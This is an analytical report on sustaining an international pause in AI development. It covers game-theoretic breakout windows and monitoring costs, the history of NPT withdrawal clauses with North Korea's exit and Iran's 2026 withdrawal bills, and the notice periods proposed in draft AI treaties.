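If the leader can restart immediately, the follower's window equals its catch-up time, which falls to the critical length of 6.89 months in month 18.9 of the pause. At month 18, adequate monitoring still leaves each country with a payoff of 1.044, slightly more than the 1.0 it would get from racing. By month 24, the payoff from cooperating is 0.699 after monitoring costs. Inspectors could still deter a breakout then, but neither country would be willing to pay for them.

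The 36-month pause therefore becomes unsustainable about halfway through, although neither side has cheated or narrowed the gap. Passing the test doesn't guarantee cooperation, because mutual racing remains an equilibrium throughout. A country that expects its rival to race does better by racing too.

### Deterrence with a one-in-three chance of detection

At the start of the pause, the minimum monitoring rate is 0.032 findings a month. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to discover a secret programme, and would have a 32 percent chance of discovering it within the 12-month window.

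This deters cheating because a cheat has more to lose than to gain. Success raises its payoff from 2.5 to 3.2, a gain of 0.7, while failure lowers it from 2.5 to 1.0, a loss of 1.5. At a 32 percent chance of detection, the expected gain and loss are equal. Iklé's objection to responses that only restore the previous situation doesn't apply here, because a cheat that fails loses the benefits of the pause.

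But a country that tries to break out anyway still succeeds 68 percent of the time. This level of monitoring deters a government that weighs the outcomes as Gan does, but gives little protection against one that values dominance more highly or underestimates the danger. Reducing the chance of success to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring (0.19 findings a month) and cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperation. Even if both countries spent as much on monitoring as they were willing to, a breakout that began on the first day would succeed about half the time.

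These results add a second standard for judging whether a treaty is verifiable. The first standard is that monitoring makes cheating not worth the risk. The second is that governments can be confident of stopping it, which takes far more monitoring. Where one successful breakout could do irreversible harm, only the second standard gives much reassurance, and neither country in the main example would pay for the monitoring it requires.

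### What moves the date

Gan recalculates the last date on which the agreement can be sustained under different assumptions.

| Change to the main example | Last sustainable month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs 1 month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs 2 months to restart | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs half as much, and the leader needs 2 months to restart | 25.4 |
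| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never sustainable |
| Compute doubles every 3 months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research | 25.5 |
| Full-speed progress to AI that surpasses human scientists takes 36 months, not 18 | 19.1 |

Each month of delay in restarting shortens the agreement by about four months. The delay adds a month to the catch-up time the agreement needs, while the actual catch-up time falls by only about a quarter of a month for each month of the pause. Anything that delays a restart has this effect, including a notice period that a treaty requires even after a violation.

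*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a separate model of competing firms, also finds that a longer response lag makes abandoning a slowdown more attractive, in that model because the firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. The agreement between two models with different set-ups gives some support to the general conclusion, but not to Gan's particular dates.

Making monitoring cheaper helps more than any other single change in the table. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts until month 31.8, when too little of the pause remains for a breakout to succeed. If it costs twice as much, the critical window is 13.8 months, longer than the follower's catch-up time on the first day, so the countries never reach an agreement.

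Joint safety research extends the agreement without changing the follower's catch-up time. In Gan's baseline, the follower learns how to make AI safe at half the leader's rate. If the follower matches the leader's effort, the risk of catastrophe during and after a 36-month mutual pause falls by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 percent. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10 percent risk in his table of payoffs, which raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating is then less tempting, the countries are willing to pay more for monitoring, and the critical window falls from 6.89 to 5.44 months. Verifying the safety research would also cost something, but the agreement would still last longer than it would without joint research unless the cost of monitoring rose by more than 27 percent.

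### Rivals of similar strength

The leader's 12-month window in the main example depends on the follower having little research capacity of its own. A follower that was also six months behind, but had as much compute as the leader, would catch up in 4.4 months even if it learned nothing from the leader. This is shorter than its six-month lag because it would have more compute than the leader had when making the same progress. Deterring this follower would take 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than either country would buy. For an agreement to start at the original price of monitoring, the leader would need to be at least 11.6 months ahead, well above the AI Futures Project's estimate of four to eight months.

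If the countries start level, the model needs a different definition of success. Any secret advance puts the cheat ahead immediately, so if merely being ahead were decisive, no amount of monitoring would be enough. Gan therefore asks how large a lead the cheat must build. Let Δ be the number of months that this much progress would take at full speed from the start of the pause, and d the month in which cheating begins. Because research speed doubles every 12 months, the window is

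w = 12 × log₂[1 + (2^(Δ/12) − 1) × 2^(−d/12)]

If a 12-month lead is decisive, the window starts at 12 months. It shrinks to 7.0 months after one year of the pause (12 × log₂(1.5)) and to 3.9 months after two years (12 × log₂(1.25)).

| Rival | Window at the start | Window at month 24 | Last sustainable month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months behind, 81 percent of initial progress from diffusion (main example) | 12.0 months | 5.7 months | 18.9 |
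| Six months behind, 41 percent from diffusion | 7.6 months | 2.6 months | 2.5 |
| Six months behind, equal compute and no diffusion | 4.4 months | 1.2 months | Never sustainable |
| Equal, and a 6-month lead is decisive | 6.0 months | 1.7 months | Never sustainable |
| Equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 months | 3.9 months | 12.4 |
| Equal, and an 18-month lead is decisive | 18.0 months | 6.5 months | 22.8 |

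For close rivals, the cost of monitoring can determine whether an agreement starts. Halving the cost reduces the critical window to 3.45 months, which would be short enough for an agreement with the follower that has equal compute and needs 4.4 months to catch up.

An unequal division of power would make a pause harder to sustain. If the leader expected to win 55 percent of strategic control in an open race, and also kept that share in a pause, the follower would gain less from cooperating and more from breaking out. The last sustainable month would fall from 18.9 to 10.8. If the leader's share were 60 percent, it would fall to 2.9.

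### Whether the leader would really restart

Monitoring deters a breakout only if the follower believes that the leader will respond. With the values in the main example, the leader would respond, because a race is worth 1.0 to it and waiting is worth 0.6. Restarting recovers a share of strategic control, which outweighs for the leader the extra development cost and the added risk of catastrophe.

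The risks in that example are much lower than in Gan's simulation of AI development, where a race between the two countries ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. With the other values unchanged, joining such a race is worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8, or −0.2. Waiting can't be worth less than zero, even if the follower's advance is equally dangerous. The leader would therefore let the follower go ahead. The follower can work this out, so no amount of monitoring would deter it.

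Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, and after 6.1 months the leader would be willing to restart it. Before then, a threat to restart isn't credible, so the agreement has to survive the first six months without one. By month 10.4, the response window has shrunk so much that monitoring is too expensive. Under these risks, an agreement can be sustained only for the roughly four months between those two points.

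Lower risk doesn't solve the problem. If full-speed development carried a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of the 75 percent in Gan's baseline, a race between the two countries would carry a 28 percent chance. The leader would be willing to restart in response to cheating from the first day, but the countries would gain so little from pausing that the agreement would last only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if monitoring cost half as much. A voluntary pause therefore requires a danger large enough to justify pausing, but small enough that a country would accept it to keep up with a cheat.

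Restarting is the only response in the model. The AI Futures Project's Plan A relies instead on each side being able to destroy the other's data centres. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* doubts that governments would carry out this threat, since the injured country would lose its own data centres in return and still not catch up. It argues that the threat is credible only while both governments remain convinced that a fast race would be unacceptably dangerous. That same conviction makes the threat to restart less credible, so the two threats could complement each other, but only if governments were willing to destroy data centres.

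### How much depends on the assumptions

Gan describes the values that countries place on survival and control as illustrative. They aren't based on evidence, and the results depend heavily on them. If strategic control were worth 8 instead of 4, the same formulas would give a critical window of 8.9 months, and the agreement would last only until about month 11. If control were worth 2, a country would gain no more from breakout than from cooperation, so no deterrent would be needed. Negotiators therefore can't use the figure of 18.9 months to set a treaty's length. The more dependable result is that an agreement fails sooner when governments value control more.

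The main example also assumes that the leader would always need 12 months to make its own secret breakout decisive, even though its compute grows too. If the leader instead needs a lead equal to 12 months of full-speed progress, its breakout time falls faster than the follower's catch-up time, and the last sustainable month moves from 18.9 to 12.4. If its breakout is decisive only once it reaches AI that surpasses human scientists, which is 18 months away at full speed, the last sustainable month remains 18.9.

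Gan's rate of compute growth may be too high. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, reported in October 2026 that quarterly additions to AI computing capacity had been doubling every 9 months since 2024, or growing about 2.5 times a year, compared with roughly 6 times in 2023. If the total stock also came to double every 9 months, the follower's research speed would double every 18 months instead of every 12. In the simple formula, catch-up time would then reach the critical 6.89 months after about 25 months of the pause, compared with 17 at Gan's rate.

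On the other hand, Gan may underestimate how much each increase in compute helps. His square-root rule means ten times the compute makes research 3.2 times as fast. Forethought cites an AI Futures Project estimate that the same increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, about 5 times as fast. With Gan's six-month doubling, that would move the date in the simple formula from 17 months to 12. Combining the higher estimate with the slower growth that Epoch AI observed gives about 18 months, so the two corrections nearly cancel out.

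A treaty could change the growth rate. According to Forethought, compute under Plan A doubles about every 5 months from 2030 to 2033, and then only every one to three years. At those slower rates, the simple formula with Gan's square-root rule gives a critical date roughly three to eight years into a pause. If compute and methods both stopped improving, the window wouldn't shrink.

But a secret programme can also get more compute without new chips by diverting existing ones from other uses. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-equipped AI developers together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute. A follower that doubled its research compute by diverting chips from customers would immediately gain as much research speed as six months of growth would bring in Gan's model. The follower's total stock of chips is therefore a better guide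 to its breakout time than the number it currently uses for research.

The model also assumes that every finding is true and public, so it leaves out false alarms. A mistaken finding could start the race that the pause was meant to prevent, so more intensive monitoring might be dangerous as well as costly. Gan also leaves out repeated renewals, which he notes could make cooperation easier by giving each side a longer future to protect.

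The benefit of the pause depends on what happens after the first country reaches AI that surpasses human scientists. In the simulation, a 24-month mutual pause with safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe from 80 percent to 7 percent if the danger from both programmes ends at that point, perhaps because that country stops the other. If the second country continues at its own pace and with weaker safety research, the risk is 79 percent after the same pause and 99 percent without any slowdown.

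Perhaps the most disputable assumption is that the follower succeeds once it catches up with the paused leader. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day still finishes second, so its breakout would not be decisive if only arriving first mattered. The game gives a follower that cheats successfully the full value of strategic control. With Gan's other values unchanged, a breakout is more attractive than cooperation only if it delivers at least 78 percent of that control. The shrinking window therefore threatens the agreement only if a country can turn a temporary lead into lasting power before its rival restarts and overtakes it.

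## Withdrawal clauses, and how North Korea used one

The supreme-interests clause, which lets a party leave a treaty lawfully after giving notice, dates from 1963. Only North Korea has used the version in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement under which all but five members renounce nuclear weapons.

### Why states insist on a right to leave

Governments accept a limit more readily if they can withdraw when circumstances change. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests except those underground. The American negotiators needed the Senate's consent. Some senators might have demanded a right to resume testing if China, which was not expected to join, began testing above ground, as it did in 1964. In *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*, Bunn and Timerbaev (2005) trace the test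 ban's withdrawal clause partly to this concern. Bunn had helped negotiate the NPT for the United States, and Timerbaev for the Soviet Union.

The American and British draft listed specific grounds for leaving. *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History* (Nielsen and Simpson, 2004) describes three that the negotiators discussed: a violation by another party, a dangerous test by a country outside the treaty, and an explosion that nobody could attribute. The draft also let a party that wanted to leave request a conference of all parties to assess the situation.

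The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, objected to the list. He argued that any country could abandon a treaty that had become contrary to its supreme interests, and he wanted no wording that hinted at China. The compromise dropped both the list and the conference. A party could leave on three months' notice to the others if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the subject of the treaty had jeopardized its supreme interests.

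The NPT required a larger sacrifice, because most of its members would give up a weapon that a few others kept. West Germany and Italy worried about renouncing nuclear weapons for good when NATO might one day dissolve. Secretary of State Dean Rusk named the end of NATO and the outbreak of war as events that could justify leaving. The right to leave therefore helped bring in countries that could have built a bomb, but it also weakened everyone's promise.

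In *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal*, Ford, a former US assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, defends keeping the right to withdraw, even though he wants to deter nearly every use of it. He imagines that US alliances have collapsed and that Russia or China is about to invade a country such as Poland or Taiwan. He doubts that anyone could in good conscience tell that country to give up its existence for the sake of nonproliferation. He adds that no actual or threatened withdrawal so far has come close to this case.

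### How the test ban's clause became Article X

The United States and the Soviet Union reused the test ban's wording in Article X of the NPT, with two additions. A departing state must notify the UN Security Council as well as the other parties, and its notice must describe the events it believes have jeopardized its supreme interests.

Other governments wanted the draft to make withdrawal either harder or easier, but the text stayed as it was. Egypt thought withdrawal should depend on an actual violation, or on someone supplying nuclear weapons to another state. Nigeria wanted to add grounds, including a neighbour's failure to join. Brazil wanted a state to be free to leave over circumstances that merely "may affect" its interests, and it objected to the Security Council having a role in the workings of a treaty. The American delegate answered that the Council ought to discuss a situation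 that could affect international peace. The Soviet delegate said the Council would do its job better if it heard the reasons directly from the state that was leaving.

Bunn and Timerbaev say the three months give the Council's members time to consult, find out what the withdrawal would lead to and negotiate a resolution. That purpose is sensible, but it doesn't explain why the period is three months. Nielsen and Simpson report that the drafters took the three months from the test ban and that nobody seems to have objected. Neither history mentions any estimate of how long a departing state would need to build a bomb, or how long the others would need to stop it.

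The notice period had to serve a different purpose in each of the two treaties. When a state leaves a test ban, its rivals can respond by testing too, so three months gives them time to prepare. Most members of the NPT have no bomb and can't offset a neighbour's new one without leaving the treaty themselves, so they need enough time to stop the neighbour from getting one.

### The default law of treaties

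The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties provides rules for matters that a treaty leaves open. It doesn't formally apply to older treaties such as the NPT, but governments and courts treat many of its rules as customary law that binds every state.

| Article | Rule |
|---|---|
| 54 | A party may leave as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent |
| 56 | If the treaty has no exit clause, a party may leave only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and must give at least 12 months' notice |
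| 60 | After a material breach, the injured parties may suspend or end the treaty, subject to conditions |
| 62 | A party may leave after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if those circumstances were essential to its consent and the change radically transforms what it still has to do |
| 70 | Leaving ends future obligations but doesn't cancel rights and liabilities that already exist |

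Under these rules, a treaty with no withdrawal provision is harder to leave than one with a supreme-interests clause, and its minimum notice period is four times as long as the NPT's.

Article 60 gives the victims of a violation a faster way out. In a treaty between two countries, a material breach by one entitles the other to suspend or end the agreement. In a treaty with many members, the others can suspend or end it by unanimous agreement. A member specially affected by the breach can act alone, but can only suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. If the breach radically changes everyone's position, as a secret bomb might, any innocent party may suspend its own obligations. A separate article normally requires three months' notice for these claims too, except in cases of "special urgency". A state can't escape a treaty by citing a change of circumstances that its own breach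 caused.

Under Article 70, a state that violates a treaty is still responsible for the violation after it withdraws from it. In practice this gives little protection against a breakout, because someone still has to hold the state responsible, and by then it may have the weapon.

### How much notice arms treaties require

| Treaty | Year | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | 3 months |
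| Outer Space Treaty | 1967 | 12 months |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1968 | 3 months |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1972 | 3 months |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972 | 6 months |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1987 | 6 months |
| Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe | 1990 | 150 days |
| START | 1991 | 6 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1993 | 90 days |
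| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (not in force) | 1996 | 6 months |
| New START | 2010 | 3 months |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 2017 | 12 months, or longer if the state is at war |

Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau compared the withdrawal terms of 86 international agreements in *Exit, No Exit* (2010), treating such terms as something governments design to suit the problem at hand. The notice periods in the arms treaties above don't match breakout times. Most are three or six months, whatever the weapon. The ABM Treaty required twice as much notice as the Biological Weapons Convention, although a country would probably need years to build a national missile defence and far less time to make a small stock of a biological agent.

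The United States has twice left a major arms treaty after six months' notice. On 13 December 2001, President George W. Bush announced that it would leave the ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences, saying the treaty stopped the country from defending itself against terrorists and "rogue" states. Joyner (2012), in *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?*, points out that Bush cited no specific extraordinary event, and that no government, including Russia's, disputed the validity of his reason. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. Two days later, builders broke ground for interceptor silos in Alaska, and the first interceptor arrived in July 2004. Russia therefore had 31 months between the announcement and the first interceptor, including the six-month notice period.

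The INF Treaty banned American and Russian ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States had been accusing Russia of violating it since 2014. On 2 February 2019, the United States gave notice of withdrawal and immediately suspended its own obligations, citing Russia's breach. The treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later, on 18 August, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile with a range the treaty had banned. It could test so soon because it already had a suitable missile and launcher.

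The United States gave six months' notice when it left the ABM Treaty and again when it left the INF Treaty. The notice period made up about a fifth of Russia's warning in the ABM case and nearly all of it in the INF case.

### What inspectors found in North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 under pressure from the Soviet Union, which had made joining a condition for supplying nuclear power stations. Members have 18 months to conclude an inspection agreement with the IAEA, but North Korea took more than six years. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (Peh and Park, 2026) covers the case from there to 2003.

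IAEA inspectors visited six times between May 1992 and February 1993. North Korea had declared that it separated plutonium from used reactor fuel once, in 1990, and obtained about 90 grams. The inspectors took samples from the sealed boxes in which workers had handled the plutonium. One form of plutonium slowly decays into americium, so the proportion of americium in a sample indicates when the plutonium was last purified. The samples indicated three rounds of separation between 1989 and 1991. IAEA officials estimated that North Korea might have 7 to 14 kilograms of plutonium. That could have been enough for one bomb, which the agency assumes takes 8 kilograms.

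The inspectors asked to see two waste sites that could have settled the matter, but North Korea refused. The IAEA then demanded a special inspection, which is a visit to a place that a state has not declared, and North Korea refused that as well.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 March 1993 | North Korea gives three months' notice of withdrawal |
| 1 April 1993 | The IAEA's board finds North Korea in non-compliance and refers it to the Security Council |
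| 11 May 1993 | The Council calls on North Korea to reconsider and admit inspectors |
| 11 June 1993 | North Korea suspends its withdrawal, one day before it would take effect |
| 21 October 1994 | The United States and North Korea sign the Agreed Framework |
| 10 January 2003 | North Korea announces that its withdrawal will take effect the next day |
| 9 October 2006 | North Korea tests a nuclear device |
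| 14 October 2006 | The Council imposes sanctions |

Detection took about four years, from the first undeclared separation in 1989 to the board's finding in 1993. For most of that time North Korea had not yet let inspectors in. Once they had access, inspectors took less than a year to produce evidence that the board accepted.

### What the first notice bought

North Korea gave two reasons in its notice: a joint American and South Korean military exercise, and the alleged bias of the inspectors. Bunn and Timerbaev judge both inadequate. Such exercises had taken place many times, and the United States had removed its nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991. Peh and Park think the real aim was to create a crisis that would bring the United States back to direct talks.

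It worked. China would not accept a resolution ordering North Korea to stay in the treaty or admit inspectors, so the Security Council only asked it to do so. But the United States opened talks in June, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal on the last possible day.

The notice period therefore gave other governments three months to negotiate before North Korea was legally free of the treaty, and it gave North Korea a deadline with which to press them. But it gave no assurance about North Korea's conduct in the meantime. The IAEA had just found North Korea in breach. Although the treaty still bound it, North Korea offered no inspections during those months, and it could already have had the disputed plutonium.

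The suspension did not end the dispute. In the spring of 1994 North Korea unloaded its reactor in a way that destroyed much of the evidence of its past operation, and the United States considered bombing the site. In June former president Jimmy Carter met the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, and the two governments returned to negotiation. They reached the Agreed Framework 16 months after the suspension. North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production under IAEA monitoring, and the United States promised energy aid, relief from sanctions and an assurance that it would not attack.

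The freeze lasted until 2002 and stopped work on a reactor that could have produced 40 to 50 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for five to ten warheads. If the reactor had run for five of the freeze's eight years, it could have produced enough for 25 to 50. The notice period helped make the freeze possible, because if North Korea could have left the treaty overnight, there would have been no time for the talks of June 1993. But what the United States was willing to offer and threaten mattered more.

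### One day's notice

In October 2002 American officials confronted North Korea with evidence that it was secretly working on uranium enrichment, a second route to a bomb. The Agreed Framework collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of December, and on 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the NPT the next day. It reasoned that it had used all but one day of the three-month notice period in 1993, so only one day remained.

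The argument is weak because a notice period exists to give others time to react to a present danger, and a ten-year-old notice that North Korea had suspended gave them no such time. Bunn and Timerbaev add that by reviving the old notice, North Korea had to rely on the reasons given in it, and an exercise held in 1993 could hardly justify leaving in 2003.

Joyner reaches the opposite conclusion. Article X lets a party leave if "it decides" that its interests are in jeopardy, so he argues that each state judges its own case, subject only to a duty of good faith. He also adopts the Japanese lawyer Masahiko Asada's reasoning that the notice requirements are duties, not conditions for withdrawal, so a state that breaks them may owe reparation but has still left. On this view, North Korea had left the treaty by 10 April 2003, three months after its announcement. Nielsen and Simpson take a middle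 position, arguing that the Council may review and judge a state's reasons but may not veto its departure.

Joyner's reading fits the text better, because the treaty leaves the decision to the withdrawing state. American officials conceded this at a 2007 meeting of NPT members, saying that the treaty gives nobody the power to stop a state from withdrawing for frivolous reasons. The members have avoided ruling on North Korea's withdrawal. Ford describes how officials at NPT conferences kept North Korea's nameplate behind the chair's desk so that nobody had to decide whether to display it.

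The Security Council could act whether or not North Korea was still bound by the NPT. Bunn and Rhinelander note in *NPT Withdrawal* that the Council's authority to deal with threats to peace comes from the UN Charter and doesn't expire with the notice period. In October 2006 the Council used that authority to order North Korea to abandon its nuclear weapons. It could have given such an order in January 2003, but China opposed one and insisted on talks, which it began hosting that April.

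So the missing 89 days made little difference. The Council imposed no sanctions in the 45 months between the announcement and the first test, and nothing suggests three more months would have changed that. In terms of the condition D + A < B, the response time was longer than any notice period states have ever agreed to.

The time available to respond was also shorter than 45 months. The Agreed Framework had left about 8,000 used fuel rods in storage in North Korea. By its own account, North Korea had extracted their plutonium by the end of June 2003, less than six months after the announcement, and in February 2005 it declared that it had nuclear weapons. A genuine three-month notice, with inspectors still guarding the rods, would have given the Council about nine months instead of six, which might have mattered if the Council had been prepared to act.

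### Whether detection was worth it

Peh and Park defend the NPT against critics, who often cite North Korea as proof that it failed. They argue that the treaty and the IAEA have no power to enforce anything, and are better judged by whether they did the job they were built for, which was to find violations and document them for those who can act.

The IAEA found by several independent methods that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it declared. American satellites had spotted the camouflaged waste sites, but only samples taken on site could show when the separation had happened. The UN Security Council based its resolution of May 1993 on the IAEA's finding rather than on American intelligence, which China or others could have dismissed. Peh and Park contrast this success with the IAEA's failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme before 1991.

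The Agreed Framework made detection worse. It confined IAEA inspectors almost entirely to the frozen sites at Yongbyon, where North Korea had its reactor, until a large part of the promised power project was complete. The IAEA could no longer look for undeclared work, and it didn't find the enrichment programme.

Peh and Park's case is convincing as a defence of inspectors but less reassuring about the treaty. Detection led to an eight-year freeze, but it also prompted North Korea to give notice of withdrawal when the inspectors asked to see more. A violator that expects exposure can use the exit clause to turn a violation into a lawful programme. Peh and Park treat enforcement as the job of the Security Council and the great powers. For North Korea's neighbours, exposing a violation is only somewhat better than missing it if nobody stops it.

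### Iran's withdrawal bills

In the autumn of 2026, Iran came closer than any other state has to following North Korea out of the NPT. On 20 September a member of parliament submitted a withdrawal bill, according to PressTV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). He argued that after two rounds of attacks on the country, membership brought it nothing but harm.

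Iran's government has not adopted the idea of leaving the treaty. On 4 October the foreign ministry's spokesman said that Iran was still a member "for now" and knew its obligations, but that the debate about leaving was very serious, according to اسپوتنیک ایران's *بقائی* (2026). Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs the parliament's national security committee, said on 28 October that the legal preparations were complete, according to the Chinese business outlet 每经网's *伊朗议会官员：退出《不扩散核武器条约》计划已准备就绪* (2026). By mid-November members of parliament were also debating whether to change the country's nuclear doctrine, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

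On 23 November Azizi said that parliament had several bills on its register and would pass them urgently once the state's leaders decided to leave the treaty (Haqqin.az, *Иран готов экстренно выйти из ДНЯО*, 2026). The leaders had not yet decided. Passing a bill would not start the three-month notice period, which runs from formal notice to the other parties and the Security Council.

Iran would have a better legal argument for withdrawing than North Korea had. Foreign attacks on nuclear sites are clearly extraordinary, and they relate far more closely to the subject of the NPT than a routine military exercise does. In 2012, when Iran's complaints were about sanctions and sabotage, Joyner already thought its reasons would be at least as strong as those the United States gave for leaving the ABM Treaty.

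Other governments would have more reason to worry about timing. Just before the attacks of 2025, Iran's breakout time was under a week. If Iran had given notice then and honoured the treaty until its withdrawal took effect, the others would have had three months and a few days of warning, nearly all of it from the notice period. Inspectors now can't reach the bombed sites, so they could not tell whether Iran was honouring the treaty during the notice period.

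Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, an Iranian legislator on Azizi's committee, said that senior officials opposed leaving and that Iran should withdraw only once it had a nuclear weapon, according to فيتو's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026). Notice given that late would provide no useful warning. He also warned that even announcing a withdrawal could hurt Iran. His reasoning shows a drawback of long and conspicuous notice, which is that the more a government expects to suffer during the notice period, the more attractive a secret violation becomes. The bills may also be useful to Iran without passing, much as the 1993 notice was useful to North Korea, because a threat to leave gives other governments a reason to bargain.

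### Reforms that governments did not adopt

North Korea's exit produced a long list of proposals. Most would leave Article X alone and attach consequences to its use.

| Proposal | Early supporters | Probable effect on North Korea in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| The Security Council automatically reviews every notice | Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA | A prompt meeting, at which China could still have blocked action |
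| A notice triggers an immediate inspection | A panel of former leaders appointed by the UN secretary-general | A demand that North Korea would probably have refused |
| A state can't leave while in violation | Germany | North Korea would have stayed legally bound |
| Inspections continue after withdrawal | The European Union | A lasting legal ban on using its declared plants for weapons |
| The state returns imported equipment and material | France, Japan | Little, because North Korea had built most of its programme itself |

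Bunn and Rhinelander show why requiring North Korea to return equipment would have achieved little. North Korea copied its reactor from a publicly available British design and probably mined most of its own uranium. It also could not return the knowledge it had gained from Soviet training. A return requirement would do more to restrain a country that depends on foreign suppliers.

When a country leaves the NPT, the inspection agreement that covers all its nuclear material lapses. An older type of agreement covers particular plants or materials and doesn't depend on NPT membership. Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's inspections when North Korea left, wants every sensitive plant to come under an agreement of the older type, so that its inspections would be "irreversible".

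Ford sets out the rest of Goldschmidt's 2020 plan. Before any new case arose, the Security Council would adopt a general and binding resolution declaring that a withdrawal is a threat to international peace, or at least that it is one when the IAEA has already found the state in violation. The resolution would also widen the IAEA's powers to investigate violators, and ban states from using previously inspected material and plants for weapons after they leave. This is the most useful of the proposals for shortening A, because governments would settle the principle before they knew which friend or rival it would affect. The Council would still have to vote on sanctions or force in each case, and a permanent member could veto them.

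Very little came of these proposals. The 2005 NPT review conference reached no substantive agreement, so it adopted none of them. In 2009 the Security Council passed Resolution 1887, in which it undertook to address any notice of withdrawal "without delay" and affirmed that a departing state remains responsible for earlier violations. But it only encouraged suppliers to include contract terms on inspections and the return of equipment. The May 2026 review conference also failed to agree on a final document, according to 每经网.

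Ford attributes the deadlock to the interests of the states that would have to agree. Iran doesn't want leaving the treaty to become harder, and Saudi Arabia and Turkey may want to keep that option open. He accuses Russia and China of tolerating proliferation when it mainly threatens the United States and its allies. Many countries in the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing states, regard the treaty as unfair because it lets five members keep nuclear weapons. They don't want to be locked into it while those five fail to disarm.

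Ford is a former American official, and the record on Russia and China is more mixed than his account suggests. Russia told the 2005 conference that it favoured political measures to hold states accountable for deciding to withdraw, as long as the treaty was not rewritten. China preferred talks in 1993, and the talks that followed led to a freeze. The non-aligned states' objection is also harder to dismiss than Ford allows, since he concedes that it is somewhat unfair to change the terms of exit after countries have signed.

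Amending Article X would be even harder. An amendment needs the approval of a majority of members, including all five recognized nuclear powers and every member of the IAEA's board. It binds only the states that ratify it, so a country thinking of leaving could decline to ratify it.

Ford therefore proposes that willing governments act without the rest. They could pass laws that automatically impose sanctions on any state that leaves the NPT after violating it, and refuse to sell nuclear technology to buyers that won't promise to return it. He accepts that this would be weaker than a binding resolution, but it wouldn't need a Security Council vote. Buyers would also have to accept the terms while they still wanted something from the seller.

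## What a fixed notice period would permit in an AI treaty

The negotiators of the NPT copied its three-month notice period from an earlier treaty, but writers on AI agreements have started to give reasons for the length they recommend. MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, requires 12 months because the period has to be long enough to disarm the country that leaves. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends four months, a period meant to be short enough for law-abiding members to get out in time.

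### Long notice to disarm, short notice to escape

Article XV of the MIRI draft contains the usual supreme-interests clause, but a country that uses it does not regain the freedom to build AI. During the 12-month notice period, it must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to train or deploy dangerous AI afterwards. It must also hand over or permanently disable its equipment for making advanced chips and every chip cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Even after it leaves, the other parties may take "protective actions" under Article XII if they have credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence. These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes, but except in emergencies the parties must first try milder measures such as sanctions.

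Scher and colleagues chose 12 months to leave ample time for a withdrawing country to hand over its chips. The Outer Space Treaty also requires 12 months' notice, but they did not readily find an earlier treaty with comparable conditions on withdrawal. They argue that the world can't let any country, member or not, create superintelligence. The main prohibition therefore still applies to a country that withdraws, even though it loses its chips and its say in how the agreement works.

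The draft has a technical body and members of the Executive Council supervise the handover. The Council would at first consist of the United States and China, so if either left, its main rival would help to supervise. A similar text on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, has an international agency supervise the handover alone. A departing government might prefer to surrender its chips to an agency, but its rival would probably trust its own inspectors more.

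Finke, a researcher at ETH Zurich, considers a different treaty, in which NATO's members and China agree to cap the compute anyone may use to train a model. Some countries with smaller AI industries stay outside, and no party can switch off another's chips. One of these countries, previously far behind, then buys enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and begins to build a data centre for them. Finke wants the parties to be able to leave in time to stay ahead of it. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about 4 months to build, and the shortest planned build time for a one-gigawatt site is 12 months. Finke recommends 4 months' notice, which is shorter than about seven in ten of the notice periods in the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau compared.

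MIRI's 12 months is a minimum notice period, and Finke's 4 months is a maximum. If the parties to Finke's treaty had to give 12 months' notice and the outsider built its data centre in 4, the cap would still bind them for 8 months after it opened. If MIRI's draft required only 4 months' notice, inspectors would have a third of the planned time to find and remove a departing country's chips.

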